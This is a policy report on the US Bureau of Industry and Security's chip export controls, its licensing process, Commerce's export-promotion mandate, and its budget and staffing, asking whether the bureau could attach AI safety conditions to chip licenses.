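# The Bureau of Industry and Security: its capacity, Commerce's export-promotion mandate, and AI safety conditions

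## What does the Bureau of Industry and Security do?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency in the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are dual-use because the same hardware can run a bank's customer service or a weapons laboratory's simulations. The bureau writes the rules on what may leave the country, licenses individual sales, and investigates people who ship without permission. Its controls also cover certain firearms and commercial satellite items, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The Commerce Department also helps American firms sell abroad.

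### The law and the rules

Most of the bureau's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. Congress gave the authority to the President, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it on the President's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps lists of controlled items and of foreign parties that pose a threat, requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, demands information, and inspects or seizes goods. The conditions can bind foreigners as well as Americans. The Secretary may also take any other necessary step that the law does not prohibit.

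Congress set out the purposes these powers must serve. ECRA's policy statement in the U.S. Code includes keeping items from being used in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers American military superiority and foreign policy, including human rights. The government must weigh the economic effect of its controls, and under the statement the competitiveness of American firms is part of national security. Concern for sales is therefore part of the statute, regardless of the department's habits. The government may use the authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives". Hardly any control could serve every objective at once, so the phrase should probably be read more loosely, but a control must serve at least one of them.

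ECRA also spares the bureau much of the procedure that other regulators go through. With narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts export-control work from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act on public rulemaking and on review by courts. The bureau can therefore put a rule into force first and take comments afterward, and a company that loses a licensing decision has few ways to fight it before a judge. (For "emerging and foundational" technologies, ECRA does require a comment period.)

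The bureau writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List, a catalog of controlled items. Whether a sale needs a license depends on why the government controls the item and where it is going, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The rules also cover resale of goods from one foreign country to another and foreign-made products with more than a minimal share of American content.

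Whether an exporter needs a license also depends on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so, and an exporter needs a license to send them US items. The bureau decides who goes on the list together with other agencies, through a committee that votes on each proposal within 30 days. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal as far as the President, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a reference site for customs rules.

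### The bureau's units

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs the bureau and its three operating units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices* page lists the units and their duties. Export Administration writes the rules and licenses exports. In November 2026, an official was performing the duties of its assistant secretary, and the post of deputy under secretary for policy was vacant. Export Enforcement investigates violations. Its special agents are sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods leaving the country. Its analysts search intelligence and public records to advise on license applications, so enforcement staff also have a part in licensing.

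The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which the bureau added in fiscal year 2022, reviews technology coming into American networks from foreign adversaries, rather than technology leaving the country. In January 2025, for instance, the bureau banned certain sales and imports of internet-connected cars containing Chinese or Russian components. GAO treats this work as separate from the traditional export-control mission, so the bureau's total headcount includes staff who don't work on chip controls.

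### Why chips became the central task

Advanced chips became central to the bureau's work on October 7, 2022, when it restricted China's access to the most powerful ones and to the equipment for making them. Its stated reasons were military. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a law firm's summary, quotes the bureau on China's ability to build advanced weapons and speed up military decisions. Training and running the strongest AI models takes very large numbers of these chips, so a government that controls the chips has some control over the models. More rules followed in October 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers, but by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule.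 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". Bureau officials also attribute their growing workload to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the firearms licensing they took over from the State Department in 2020.

### One license from start to finish

Suppose that a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur orders several thousand advanced AI chips from an American designer.

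The seller has to work out whether it needs a license, and since November 19, 2026, it has needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason was a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. If the buyer had an American parent company, the seller could report the sale instead of getting a license. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once and stays open to comment for 60 days. It uses the term "super intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official texts.

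The same rule covers computing power that customers rent remotely. The seller needs a license, wherever the data center is, if it knows that the center will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that the bureau adds up across linked sites.

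The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the license process, but the President or other parts of the executive branch can set the policy it applies. The bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and in January the bureau changed its rule to allow such sales.

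Next the seller files an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR on licensing, sets a time limit of 90 calendar days, starting when the application enters the bureau's system. In the first nine days, licensing officers check the paperwork and the chip's classification. They can approve the application, announce that they intend to deny it, send it back because the sale needs no license, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, so the bureau decides alone only where they have waived review for that type of case.

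For an unfamiliar buyer, the bureau may also want a pre-license check, which is an end-use check made before it decides on the application. Inspectors try to establish who the buyer is and whether the application is truthful. The time this takes normally does not count toward the deadline for a decision. If the buyer or its government blocks the check, the bureau takes that into account.

Each of the three departments then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If a department does not answer in time, the bureau treats it as having no objection. Defense and State have the most input on chips because national security and regional stability are among their main concerns, while Energy concentrates on nuclear risks.

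The reviewers do not always see the whole file. Officials told GAO that the bureau kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site that few people in the other departments could open. They also said that Energy's reviewers did not always know a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, through which they could get the missing information.

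If the departments cannot agree on our Malaysian case, it goes up a ladder:

| Body | How it decides | Days to decide | How a department appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair decides, after considering the departments' views | 14 | In writing within 5 days, from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | In writing within 5 days, from the head of the department |
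| Export Administration Review Board, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | Majority vote | 11 | In writing within 5 days, from the head of the department |
| The President | Alone | No limit in the regulation | No further appeal |

The nine days of screening, 30 days of review and three appeal windows total exactly 90 days. A case can take longer because the 90 days don't include time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for another government to give assurances about the buyer.

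The process for resolving license disputes favors the bureau at the lowest level. The Operating Committee is part of the bureau's Export Administration, and its chair can overrule a department that objects. At higher levels a majority decides, so Commerce can lose. However, a senior official must sign each appeal within five days, and a department that misses the deadline must accept the decision. Few cabinet members will want to spend a week fighting over one shipment, so presumably most disputes end at the lower levels.

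If the bureau approves the application, the license covers a fixed quantity and dollar value and normally lasts four years. It may include license conditions, which the exporter or buyer must follow after the sale. The exporter must send these in writing to whoever has to follow them, and is responsible for any that the license does not assign to someone else. The bureau has sometimes removed conditions that the reviewing departments had agreed on. If the bureau intends to deny an application, it first sends the exporter its reasons and allows 20 days for a response.

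The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps legal authority over chips after they ship. It can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and can order a shipment in transit to return or unload. It can also carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check of whether the chips are where they should be and are being used as the buyer promised. Export control officers, bureau officials stationed abroad, do much of this work. GAO counted 37,943 license applications processed and 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, covering goods of every kind and checks both before and after shipment. However, American inspectors cannot enter a data center in Malaysia without the government's permission. If Malaysia refuses, the bureau can punish the refusal but cannot inspect the chips.

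### Security conditions and safety conditions

That whole procedure exists to keep sensitive goods out of the wrong hands, and a security condition does the same job: it aims to keep chips or computing power away from adversaries. The January 2026 rule on the H200 contains one. Before the chips go to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test them and confirm that they stay within the permitted technical limits. (The example is not a pure one. The Congressional Research Service cite press reports that the detour mainly lets the government collect a 25% import tariff on the chips.)

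A safety condition addresses dangers from AI systems themselves, whoever runs them. A hypothetical license might let the Kuala Lumpur company train a large model on its chips only if outside experts test the model for dangerous abilities before release and the company reports serious incidents to Washington. Putting these terms in a chip license would provide leverage, because a buyer who badly needs the chips will accept terms it would otherwise refuse. But the company could violate them without moving a chip or involving an adversary, so counting chips would not catch the violation. The condition would also apply to allies and American firms, which the November rule mostly does not affect. Some requirements would serve both purposes. For example, a duty to guard a trained model against theft keeps it from adversaries and from people who would remove its safeguards.

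ECRA clearly lets the Secretary put conditions on licenses, but it is less clear that AI safety conditions would fit the purposes listed in the statute. A test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons fits the purpose concerning weapons of mass destruction fairly well. A rule against accidents, or against AI systems that escape their operators' control, does not obviously fit any of the purposes, and the government would probably have to present it as foreign policy or as a commitment under an international agreement. The bureau came close to regulating models with the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, their own entry on the control list. That entry restricted who could obtain the weights but did not require anyone to make the model safe, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

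### Four tests of credible administration

ECRA sets no standard for judging whether an agency like this could administer safety conditions in a way that firms and governments would take seriously, so this report uses four tests of its own. Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another, so a bureau that detected every breach but punished none would still fail.

1. Does it have enough skilled people? Comparing a chip with a performance limit takes an engineer and a data sheet. Judging whether a company tested its model properly takes someone who could have run the test, and AI companies want to hire the same person.
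2. Can it see whether a buyer keeps a condition? If it cannot, the honest buyer pays for the testing and the dishonest one saves the money.
3. Will it penalize a favored firm or country? Nobody in Washington defends a smuggler with a shell company. A large American chip designer has friends there, and an ally may be helping with something more urgent that month.
4. Are its decisions steady enough for others to trust? A government that sets up a testing program to satisfy an American license needs to expect the requirement to last. Under the bureau's licensing regulation, a license condition generally lapses once the item no longer needs a license, so a safety condition could last only as long as the chip control underneath it. The AI Diffusion Rule went from publication to the announcement that nobody would enforce it in four months.

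## Why does the Commerce Department both promote and restrict exports?

Critics of the bureau's place in the Commerce Department often complain of a "dual mandate", meaning that the department both promotes American exports and restricts dangerous ones. The term covers three separate things. Congress, through ECRA, requires the bureau to weigh economic harm before it restricts a sale. The department as a whole exists largely to help American business. And a president or commerce secretary may want a sale for other reasons, such as a trade deal or good relations with a foreign government. These call for different remedies. Moving the bureau to another department would separate it from the export promoters, but ECRA would still require it to weigh economic harm, and the President could still want the sale.

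### What Congress requires the bureau to weigh

Under ECRA's policy statement, the government may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary. Congress also declared that American leadership in technology depends on firms that are "competitive in global markets". The government must continually evaluate how its controls affect that leadership and use the results to avoid harming it.

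None of this is an order to promote exports, though the previous law came closer to one. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had the same clause about the economy, but in it Congress also declared a policy "to encourage trade with all countries" with which the United States had diplomatic or trading relations, unless the President found the trade to be against the national interest. ECRA's policy statement has no such line. Congress now asks the bureau to protect a technological lead, which a sale can help or harm. Revenue from chips funds the next design, but the chips may help the buyer catch up. ECRA does not specify which effect should count for more, and courts can hardly review the bureau's decisions, so the choice is left to the people in office.

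The bureau would have to weigh safety conditions in the same way. If it made a foreign cloud company pay for outside testing of its models, the company might look for chips from a supplier that didn't require testing. Congress anticipated the general problem. It declared in ECRA that controls the United States imposes alone on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective, and that the government should use them only to protect specific American interests. The bureau would therefore need allies with similar rules or a product that buyers could not get from anyone else.

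The Bureau of Industry and Security ranks its aims more plainly than Congress did. *BIS guiding principles* calls security the bureau's "paramount concern". The document probably dates from about 2002, since it mentions the White House's Office of Homeland Security rather than the later Department of Homeland Security. In it, the bureau commits to act on credible evidence that a dual-use export threatens security, and to avoid hurting the competitiveness of American industry "without any appreciable national security benefits".

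Read literally, that rule gives sales priority only when a control adds no real security. This is sensible for chips that might reach an adversary's army, but it could work badly for a safety condition. A requirement that prevents accidents but does not hinder an adversary might not count as a national security benefit, in which case competitiveness would take priority.

### What the rest of the department is for

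The Bureau of Industry and Security's *About BIS* page describes a national security mission that rests on "technology leadership" and "vigilant export controls". The fuller mission statement in GAO's 2025 audit adds foreign policy and economic objectives.

Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), promotes American exports. The Commerce Department's *International Trade Administration* page gives its mission as "to foster prosperity by enhancing the international competitiveness of U.S. industry". ITA's *About Us* page lists "Promote U.S. exports" first among its tasks and puts its workforce at about 2,200 people in more than 100 American cities and 80 foreign markets. ITA also enforces the laws against unfairly priced imports. In 2012 the Commerce Department's *Mission Statement* described the department's overall purpose in terms similar to ITA's, citing jobs,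 growth and "opening up new markets for U.S. goods and services".

ITA can count its successes. A federal performance page, *International Trade Administration*, credits it with helping over 92,000 businesses and organizations in fiscal 2023 and with facilitating more than $170 billion in exports. The bureau's best work is preventing someone from building a weapon, which nobody can quantify. The two agencies have separate staffs and under secretaries but share the secretary, and a secretary who wants something to announce will find it more easily in export promotion.

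### How export controls left ITA

The Commerce Department's involvement in both promoting and restricting exports is old. According to the International Trade Administration's *Brief History*, a Commerce bureau was founded in 1912 to develop markets at home and abroad, and it took on defense requirements and export controls in 1941. After the war, the department turned back toward promoting trade.

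By the late 1970s, critics of the arrangement mainly worried that controls were reducing sales. J. Kenneth Fasick, director of GAO's international division, told a House subcommittee that the government had no effective structure for reconciling promotion and control (*Administration of Export Controls*, 1979). Licensing was slow and unpredictable, and exporters could not find out what had happened to their applications. The President had recently declared that the country needed to export more.

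In 1978 the government approved over 56,000 licenses and denied 210, or fewer than four in a thousand. The denial rate understates how much licensing restricted exports, because exporters presumably didn't often apply for licenses they expected to be denied, and the government approved some applications only in amended form. Fasick thought the delays hurt exporters more than the few denials did.

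GAO proposed separating policy from licensing. An interagency committee, under a director appointed by the President, would decide what to control. Although GAO had identified the conflict of goals, it still wanted Commerce to manage the licenses, with Defense keeping a possible veto over certain types.

The Carter administration brought export promotion and export controls closer together. *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1979* made the Commerce Secretary responsible for both, and the International Trade Administration (ITA) housed both when it opened on January 2, 1980. Lionel Olmer, the under secretary for international trade, testified for Commerce when the Senate Banking Committee held hearings on export controls in 1983.

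The committee's report from that year (Reagan Library, John G. Roberts papers, *JGR/Export Administration* folder) records dissatisfaction in Congress with both licensing and enforcement. Nineteen senators had sponsored a bill to give the work to an independent Office of Strategic Trade, and two other bills would have moved enforcement to the Customs Service. The committee wanted tighter security and less paperwork for exporters, often in the same provisions.

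Congress settled for separating export controls from export promotion within the Commerce Department. The Export Administration Amendments Act, which became law on July 12, 1985, gave controls their own under secretary and two assistant secretaries, starting on October 1, 1986. On October 1, 1987, responsibility for controls moved from the International Trade Administration to a new Bureau of Export Administration.

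In the same act, however, Congress also helped exporters. It cut several licensing deadlines by a third and required the export office to keep hours that let exporters in every time zone of the continental United States reach it during their own working day at least four days a week.

The bureau took its present name on April 18, 2002, according to the legal reference site Counsel Stack. Under Secretary Kenneth Juster justified the change by listing the areas where "industry and national security intersect", as quoted in FreightWaves' *U.S. Commerce Department Renames BXA*. The list included the bureau's work on "defense trade advocacy", meaning government help for American defense companies seeking orders abroad, so fifteen years after the split, the agency that restricted exports was also promoting some.

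### The sales to Iraq

The best-known charge against Commerce concerns sales to Iraq, which began before the split and continued after it. GAO found in *Iraq* (1994) that the department approved licenses for $1.5 billion of dual-use goods between 1985 and 1990. U.S. policy was to refuse Iraq weapons, but no security controls constrained dual-use sales. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group affiliated with the University of Wisconsin's law school, counted 771 licenses in a 1991 study. Iraq received about $500 million of the goods, and the rest never arrived because contracts fell through or sanctions stopped them. The group concluded that the licensing system had suffered a "massive breakdown".

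A license approved on November 1, 1989, two years after controls left ITA, illustrates the critics' concern. Commerce allowed the sale of $139,535 of Hewlett-Packard equipment for testing surveillance radar to Salah al-Din, an Iraqi state enterprise. Intelligence officials cited by The New York Times (1991) said the enterprise was building radar for a missile development center. The department's own file noted that the buyer was "involved in military matters", and fourteen months later the buyer's plant was a primary target for allied bombers.

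In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Commerce sent a House subcommittee a list of its Iraq licenses with the sentence about military matters missing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Iraqi Arms Sales Files Were Altered* (1992), the department's inspector general found 68 changes to the list and called five of them "misleading and unjustified". Those five concerned $1 billion of military trucks, about two-thirds of the value of everything Commerce had licensed for Iraq. By June 1992 the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. An official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1993) denied knowing of any attempt to deceive.

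It is much less clear that Commerce's desire for sales caused the approvals. Dennis Kloske, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told Congress that the administration had ignored warnings about exports to Iraq. He said the State Department had overruled many of Commerce's objections to keep diplomatic lines open. Kloske had an obvious interest in blaming another department, and Republicans said he had authorized the changes to the list. But the House subcommittee's chief counsel told The New York Times the general view was that Commerce had been following government policy.

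Other agencies also helped Iraq buy American goods. According to GAO's *Agricultural Chemicals to Iraq* (1992), the United States financed about $5 billion of farm exports to Iraq through Agriculture Department programs from fiscal 1983 through 1990. Foreign policy influenced the decision to continue the financing despite growing evidence of irregularities and Iraqi debts of about $100 billion. The $5 billion was more than three times the value of Commerce's licenses, and Agriculture had no export-control bureau that a promotion mandate could have corrupted.

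The Iraq case is therefore fairly weak evidence that Commerce's export-promotion mission distorts its licensing decisions, and better evidence that a licensing agency will comply when the White House and the State Department want to keep a customer happy. The altered list is a separate failing, which should worry anyone who relies on Congress to supervise the bureau.

The reforms that followed mostly gave outsiders more access to the bureau's work. New rules barred exporters from knowingly supplying chemical weapon, biological weapon or missile projects, and the administration told Commerce to refer more applications to other agencies. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* argued that the rules made no real change to licensing, and put the Pentagon's share at only about 100 cases a year.

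The critics had a point. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) looked at eight countries suspected of having nuclear weapons programs and counted more than 1,500 licenses for dual-use sales to them, mostly of fast computers. Weak procedures had let some sensitive applications through without review by the Energy Department. In December 1995 the President issued Executive Order 12981, which GAO identifies as the basis of today's review process. That process gives Defense, State and Energy a say in license applications without moving the bureau out of Commerce.

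### Satellites and firearms

The State Department licenses munitions under the Arms Export Control Act, and Commerce licenses dual-use goods under its own statute, but some goods could plausibly belong to either department. Commercial communications satellites are a hard case because the same technology can serve a broadcaster or an army. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* concentrated on these satellites, high-performance computers, and machine tools when it examined American controls on sales to China.

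The bureau now licenses some satellite items, and certain firearms moved to Commerce in 2020. Goods that move there come under ECRA's language on competitiveness and a secretary who is also responsible for promoting exports. An administration can therefore change how officials weigh a sale by changing which department handles it.

### The case for keeping controls in Commerce

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, debates over export controls tend to divide people who want looser controls to help exports from those who fear that loosening them will compromise security. Defenders of the Commerce arrangement say there is less conflict between the two aims. In a 2001 speech, the head of the Bureau of Export Administration said they were compatible, while acknowledging that listeners might think otherwise.

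The most practical argument for housing export controls in Commerce is that they depend on industry. Exporters classify their products, check buyers and pass on license conditions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security sees only a small part of this. The bureau says in its principles that "U.S. security cannot be achieved without the active cooperation of the private sector." Companies will presumably speak more freely to officials who understand their business. This supports having clear rules and good relations with exporters, but an agency in another department could have both. Tax agencies also depend on honest reporting, and they get by without a mandate to increase taxpayers' sales.

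Defenders also say that Commerce knows the products. The Senate Banking Committee made a similar point in 1983, when it urged Commerce and Defense to pool their expertise on whether foreign suppliers offered comparable goods. Commerce understood markets and Defense understood military uses, and the committee thought they were wasting effort by competing. GAO's 1979 plan relied on technical experts from several agencies. Both proposals suggest that what matters is access to the right experts. A safety condition would need people who know how to test AI models, and neither market analysts nor weapons specialists can replace them.

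The strongest argument concerns needless controls. If a foreign rival sells the same product, an American ban loses the sale without keeping the product from the buyer. The rival then earns the money that would have paid for American research. Fasick added that erratic controls can give American exporters a reputation for unreliability, and they may then lose potential business to others. Exporters told GAO that the damage was significant, but GAO found it impossible to measure. The Congressional Research Service has warned that lost export sales, the figure people usually cite, may be a poor measure of the full cost to the economy.

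This argument is strong for a machine tool that several countries make and weak for a chip that no foreign company can match. Someone in the government has to judge which case applies, and the companies with the best information about foreign competitors are the ones that want to sell.

### The two missions in money

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft bill dated November 12, would give ITA $590 million for fiscal 2027, including $12 million from fees, and the bureau $414.2 million. It would let ITA spend its money on promoting trade abroad and honoring firms that expand their exports, and let the bureau spend some of its money on rewards for informers.

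On these figures, the bureau's budget would be about 70 percent of ITA's, up from less than a third in fiscal 2024. ITA's total overstates spending on export promotion because it includes work against unfair imports. Global Markets, the ITA unit that helps American companies sell abroad, had a budget of about $372 million before the Trump administration proposed to cut it. The Senate draft would give the bureau more than that.

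For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $440 million for ITA, down from the $611 million Congress enacted for fiscal 2024, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025). Global Markets would have lost more than half its budget, and its staff would have fallen from 1,323 to 814, while the unit that polices imports would have grown from 372 positions to 428. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would give ITA $590 million, $150 million more than the administration requested for fiscal 2026.

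The administration wanted to shrink the government's export sales force, but it has pushed some very large exports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill, describes ITA's funding as help for small and medium-sized businesses. Nvidia is a large company that doesn't need a trade mission to find customers for its chips. When it wanted permission to sell the H200 to China, the President announced the decision.

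## Does the bureau have enough money and staff?

The bureau has far more money than it had a decade ago, and Congress may nearly double its budget again for fiscal 2027. It has had more trouble keeping staff. By April 2026 it employed about a hundred fewer people than in 2024, and most senior posts in its licensing unit had changed hands. If the bureau took on AI safety conditions now, it would have to hire people who can evaluate model tests while it was still replacing its chip reviewers.

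### The budget

The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. GAO found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024. After inflation, it grew by about half. The later figures in the table come mainly from the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026), the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) and the two appropriations committees.

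| Fiscal year | Money | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $94 million | 403 |
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 |
| 2025 | $191 million, of which the White House budget office withheld $20 million | – |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | Roughly 610 to 630 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |
| 2027, House bill | $450 million | – |
| 2027, Senate draft | $414.2 million | – |

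(The position count for 2026 is an estimate. It is the 2027 request minus the new positions in it, which the bureau's head and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg count slightly differently.)

In March 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency money that Congress had appropriated for the bureau, or 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. Members of both parties objected, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee questioned whether the office could release only part of the emergency funds. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the law let the administration take all of the funds or none. If the office never released the $20 million, the bureau had about $171 million that year.

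In May 2025, two months later, the same administration asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget by 59 percent, to $303 million. The House committee's bill included the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee approved only $211 million, according to the newsletter's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The spending law that President Trump signed on January 23, 2026 gave the bureau $235 million, which covered about two-fifths of the requested increase.

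Both chambers are much closer to the request for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* puts the bureau at $450 million, which is $215 million, or 91.5 percent, above 2026. The same bill would cut ITA to $420 million, less than the bureau would receive. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate figure is 76 percent above 2026, but it comes from a text that the Senate Appropriations Committee labels a draft "in preparation for markup", the session where members amend and vote on a bill.

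None of this is law yet. Congress passed a stopgap on September 1 to fund the government through December 11, 2026, as Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's spending, so the bureau probably has to plan around $235 million until Congress passes full-year funding, and it can't hire people with money that is only proposed in a committee draft.

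### More licenses, the same number of positions

The bureau gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but Export Administration, its licensing unit, grew only from 217 to 218. GAO found that 104 of the added positions went to the new office that reviews foreign technology in American networks. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247.

The bureau processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. Applications per Export Administration position rose by roughly half, from about 114 to about 174.

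The ratio is crude, because many people in Export Administration are not licensing officers. The unit also writes regulations, monitors the defense industry, helps review foreign investments, handles treaty inspections and investigates whether imports threaten national security. Applications also differ a lot, and a firearms license may well be quicker to process than one for AI chips. Among the unit's other work, requests to classify products fell by a third over the decade, while additions to the Entity List rose from 185 a year to 465. The load per person almost certainly grew, but nobody outside the bureau can say by how much.

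The bureau itself may not know whether it has enough money and staff. GAO found that the bureau last assessed staffing needs across all its units in 2016, when it measured how often employees did each task and how long the task took. The resulting plan was supposed to guide hiring from fiscal 2018 through 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. Bureau officials couldn't confirm whether anyone had used the plan, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

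Officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the next budget. That concern was reasonable, given what happened to the $20 million. But the bureau couldn't show how it had arrived at the number of positions it requested each year. In March 2024 it produced a paper it called a workload assessment, but it did not provide the model behind the numbers when GAO asked for it.

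GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan in June 2025, and Commerce agreed. Thirteen months later, the bureau's head asked Congress to fund an enforcement unit more than twice its current size. The prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), bases the request on caseloads and the threat from adversaries and does not mention a workforce plan. The increase may still be justified, but Congress has no way to check whether 1,077 is the right number of positions or whether the bureau has divided them sensibly among its units. A plan would matter even more for safety conditions, since the bureau has never done that work and has no past workload to extrapolate from.

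### What the new money is for

Most of the requested increase is for catching violators. Kessler asked for Export Enforcement's budget to grow from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The additional $179 million is 83 percent of the $215 million increase requested for the whole bureau. The new positions would include 40 more officers stationed abroad.

Export Administration would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts, about 5 percent of the increase. Even those people would mostly serve enforcement. Kessler said they would make the technical assessments and licensing determinations on which enforcement cases rest, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that they would testify in criminal trials. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* also describes the request as money for enforcement "rather than licensing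 support". Law firms have an interest in licensing support because their clients are waiting for licenses, but Export Administration's small share of the increase supports their reading.

There is a reasonable case for this order of priorities. In its 2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than agents at comparable agencies. An unenforced rule mainly burdens the companies that obey it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

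Agents are less useful for a safety condition, at least at first. Before they can enforce a testing requirement, someone has to write it, decide which tests count, and understand the results well enough to notice a bad one. The bureau would probably put that work in Export Administration, the unit with the smaller increase. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists positions for agents, analysts, prosecution support, export-control engineers, officers abroad and tariff staff, but none for testing AI models.

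The tariff staff would cost more than the engineers. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the President can restrict imports that threaten national security, and Export Administration does the investigations. Kessler asked for another $20 million for this program, including money for 40 positions. The bureau has launched more than a dozen investigations in President Trump's second term, and the resulting tariffs cover steel, cars, medicines, lumber and semiconductors, among other goods.

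Tariff investigations and export licenses therefore compete for the same unit's experts and the same managers' time. An engineer who understands semiconductors is useful for both. The President has made tariffs central to economic policy, so a short-staffed manager will presumably protect the tariff work first. The extra positions would ease some of this pressure if Congress funds them. But the bureau expects the program to keep growing, and investigations into robotics, drones and wind turbines are already open.

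### The departures

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the bureau's staff losses in April 2026, and the trade paper Transport Topics republished it in full as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The reporters drew on more than 20 anonymous sources, LinkedIn profiles and the bureau's website. They cited figures from the government's personnel office showing that the bureau's overall headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024.

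That figure implies a drop from about 530 people to perhaps 430 in the spring of 2026, when the bureau had more than 600 funded positions. The earlier number fits well with GAO's count of 585 positions, 52 of them vacant, at the end of fiscal 2024. To fill the 1,077 positions it wants for 2027, the bureau would have to hire about 650 more people, even if nobody else left. Its target in April was to hire 100 by July. Kessler's prepared testimony in July included numbers of positions but no current headcount.

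Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its staff, by Bloomberg's count. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and three people had held some of them in that time. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at the bureau for a decade or more, under presidents of both parties. At least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licensing had also left. Bloomberg's count is less precise than the personnel office's because people don't always update their profiles, but the bureau's defenders have not disputed the scale of the departures.

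Matt Borman, the bureau's longtime expert on its dual-use regulations, was among the first to go. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that Eileen Albanese, who had run the office for national security controls, was also leaving or had already left. The bureau can replace a licensing officer within months, but it is much harder to replace someone who remembers the problems that led to odd exceptions in its regulations.

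The bureau also lost staff outside licensing. About half of the roughly 85 people who reviewed foreign technology in American networks had left or been forced out, and the administration removed two key officials from that group in January 2026 (Sherman 2026, *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*). The International Policy Office, which the Biden administration had set up to work with allies on export controls, had no staff. That may be the most serious vacancy for safety conditions on allied countries, because somebody has to explain the conditions to foreign governments and hear their objections.

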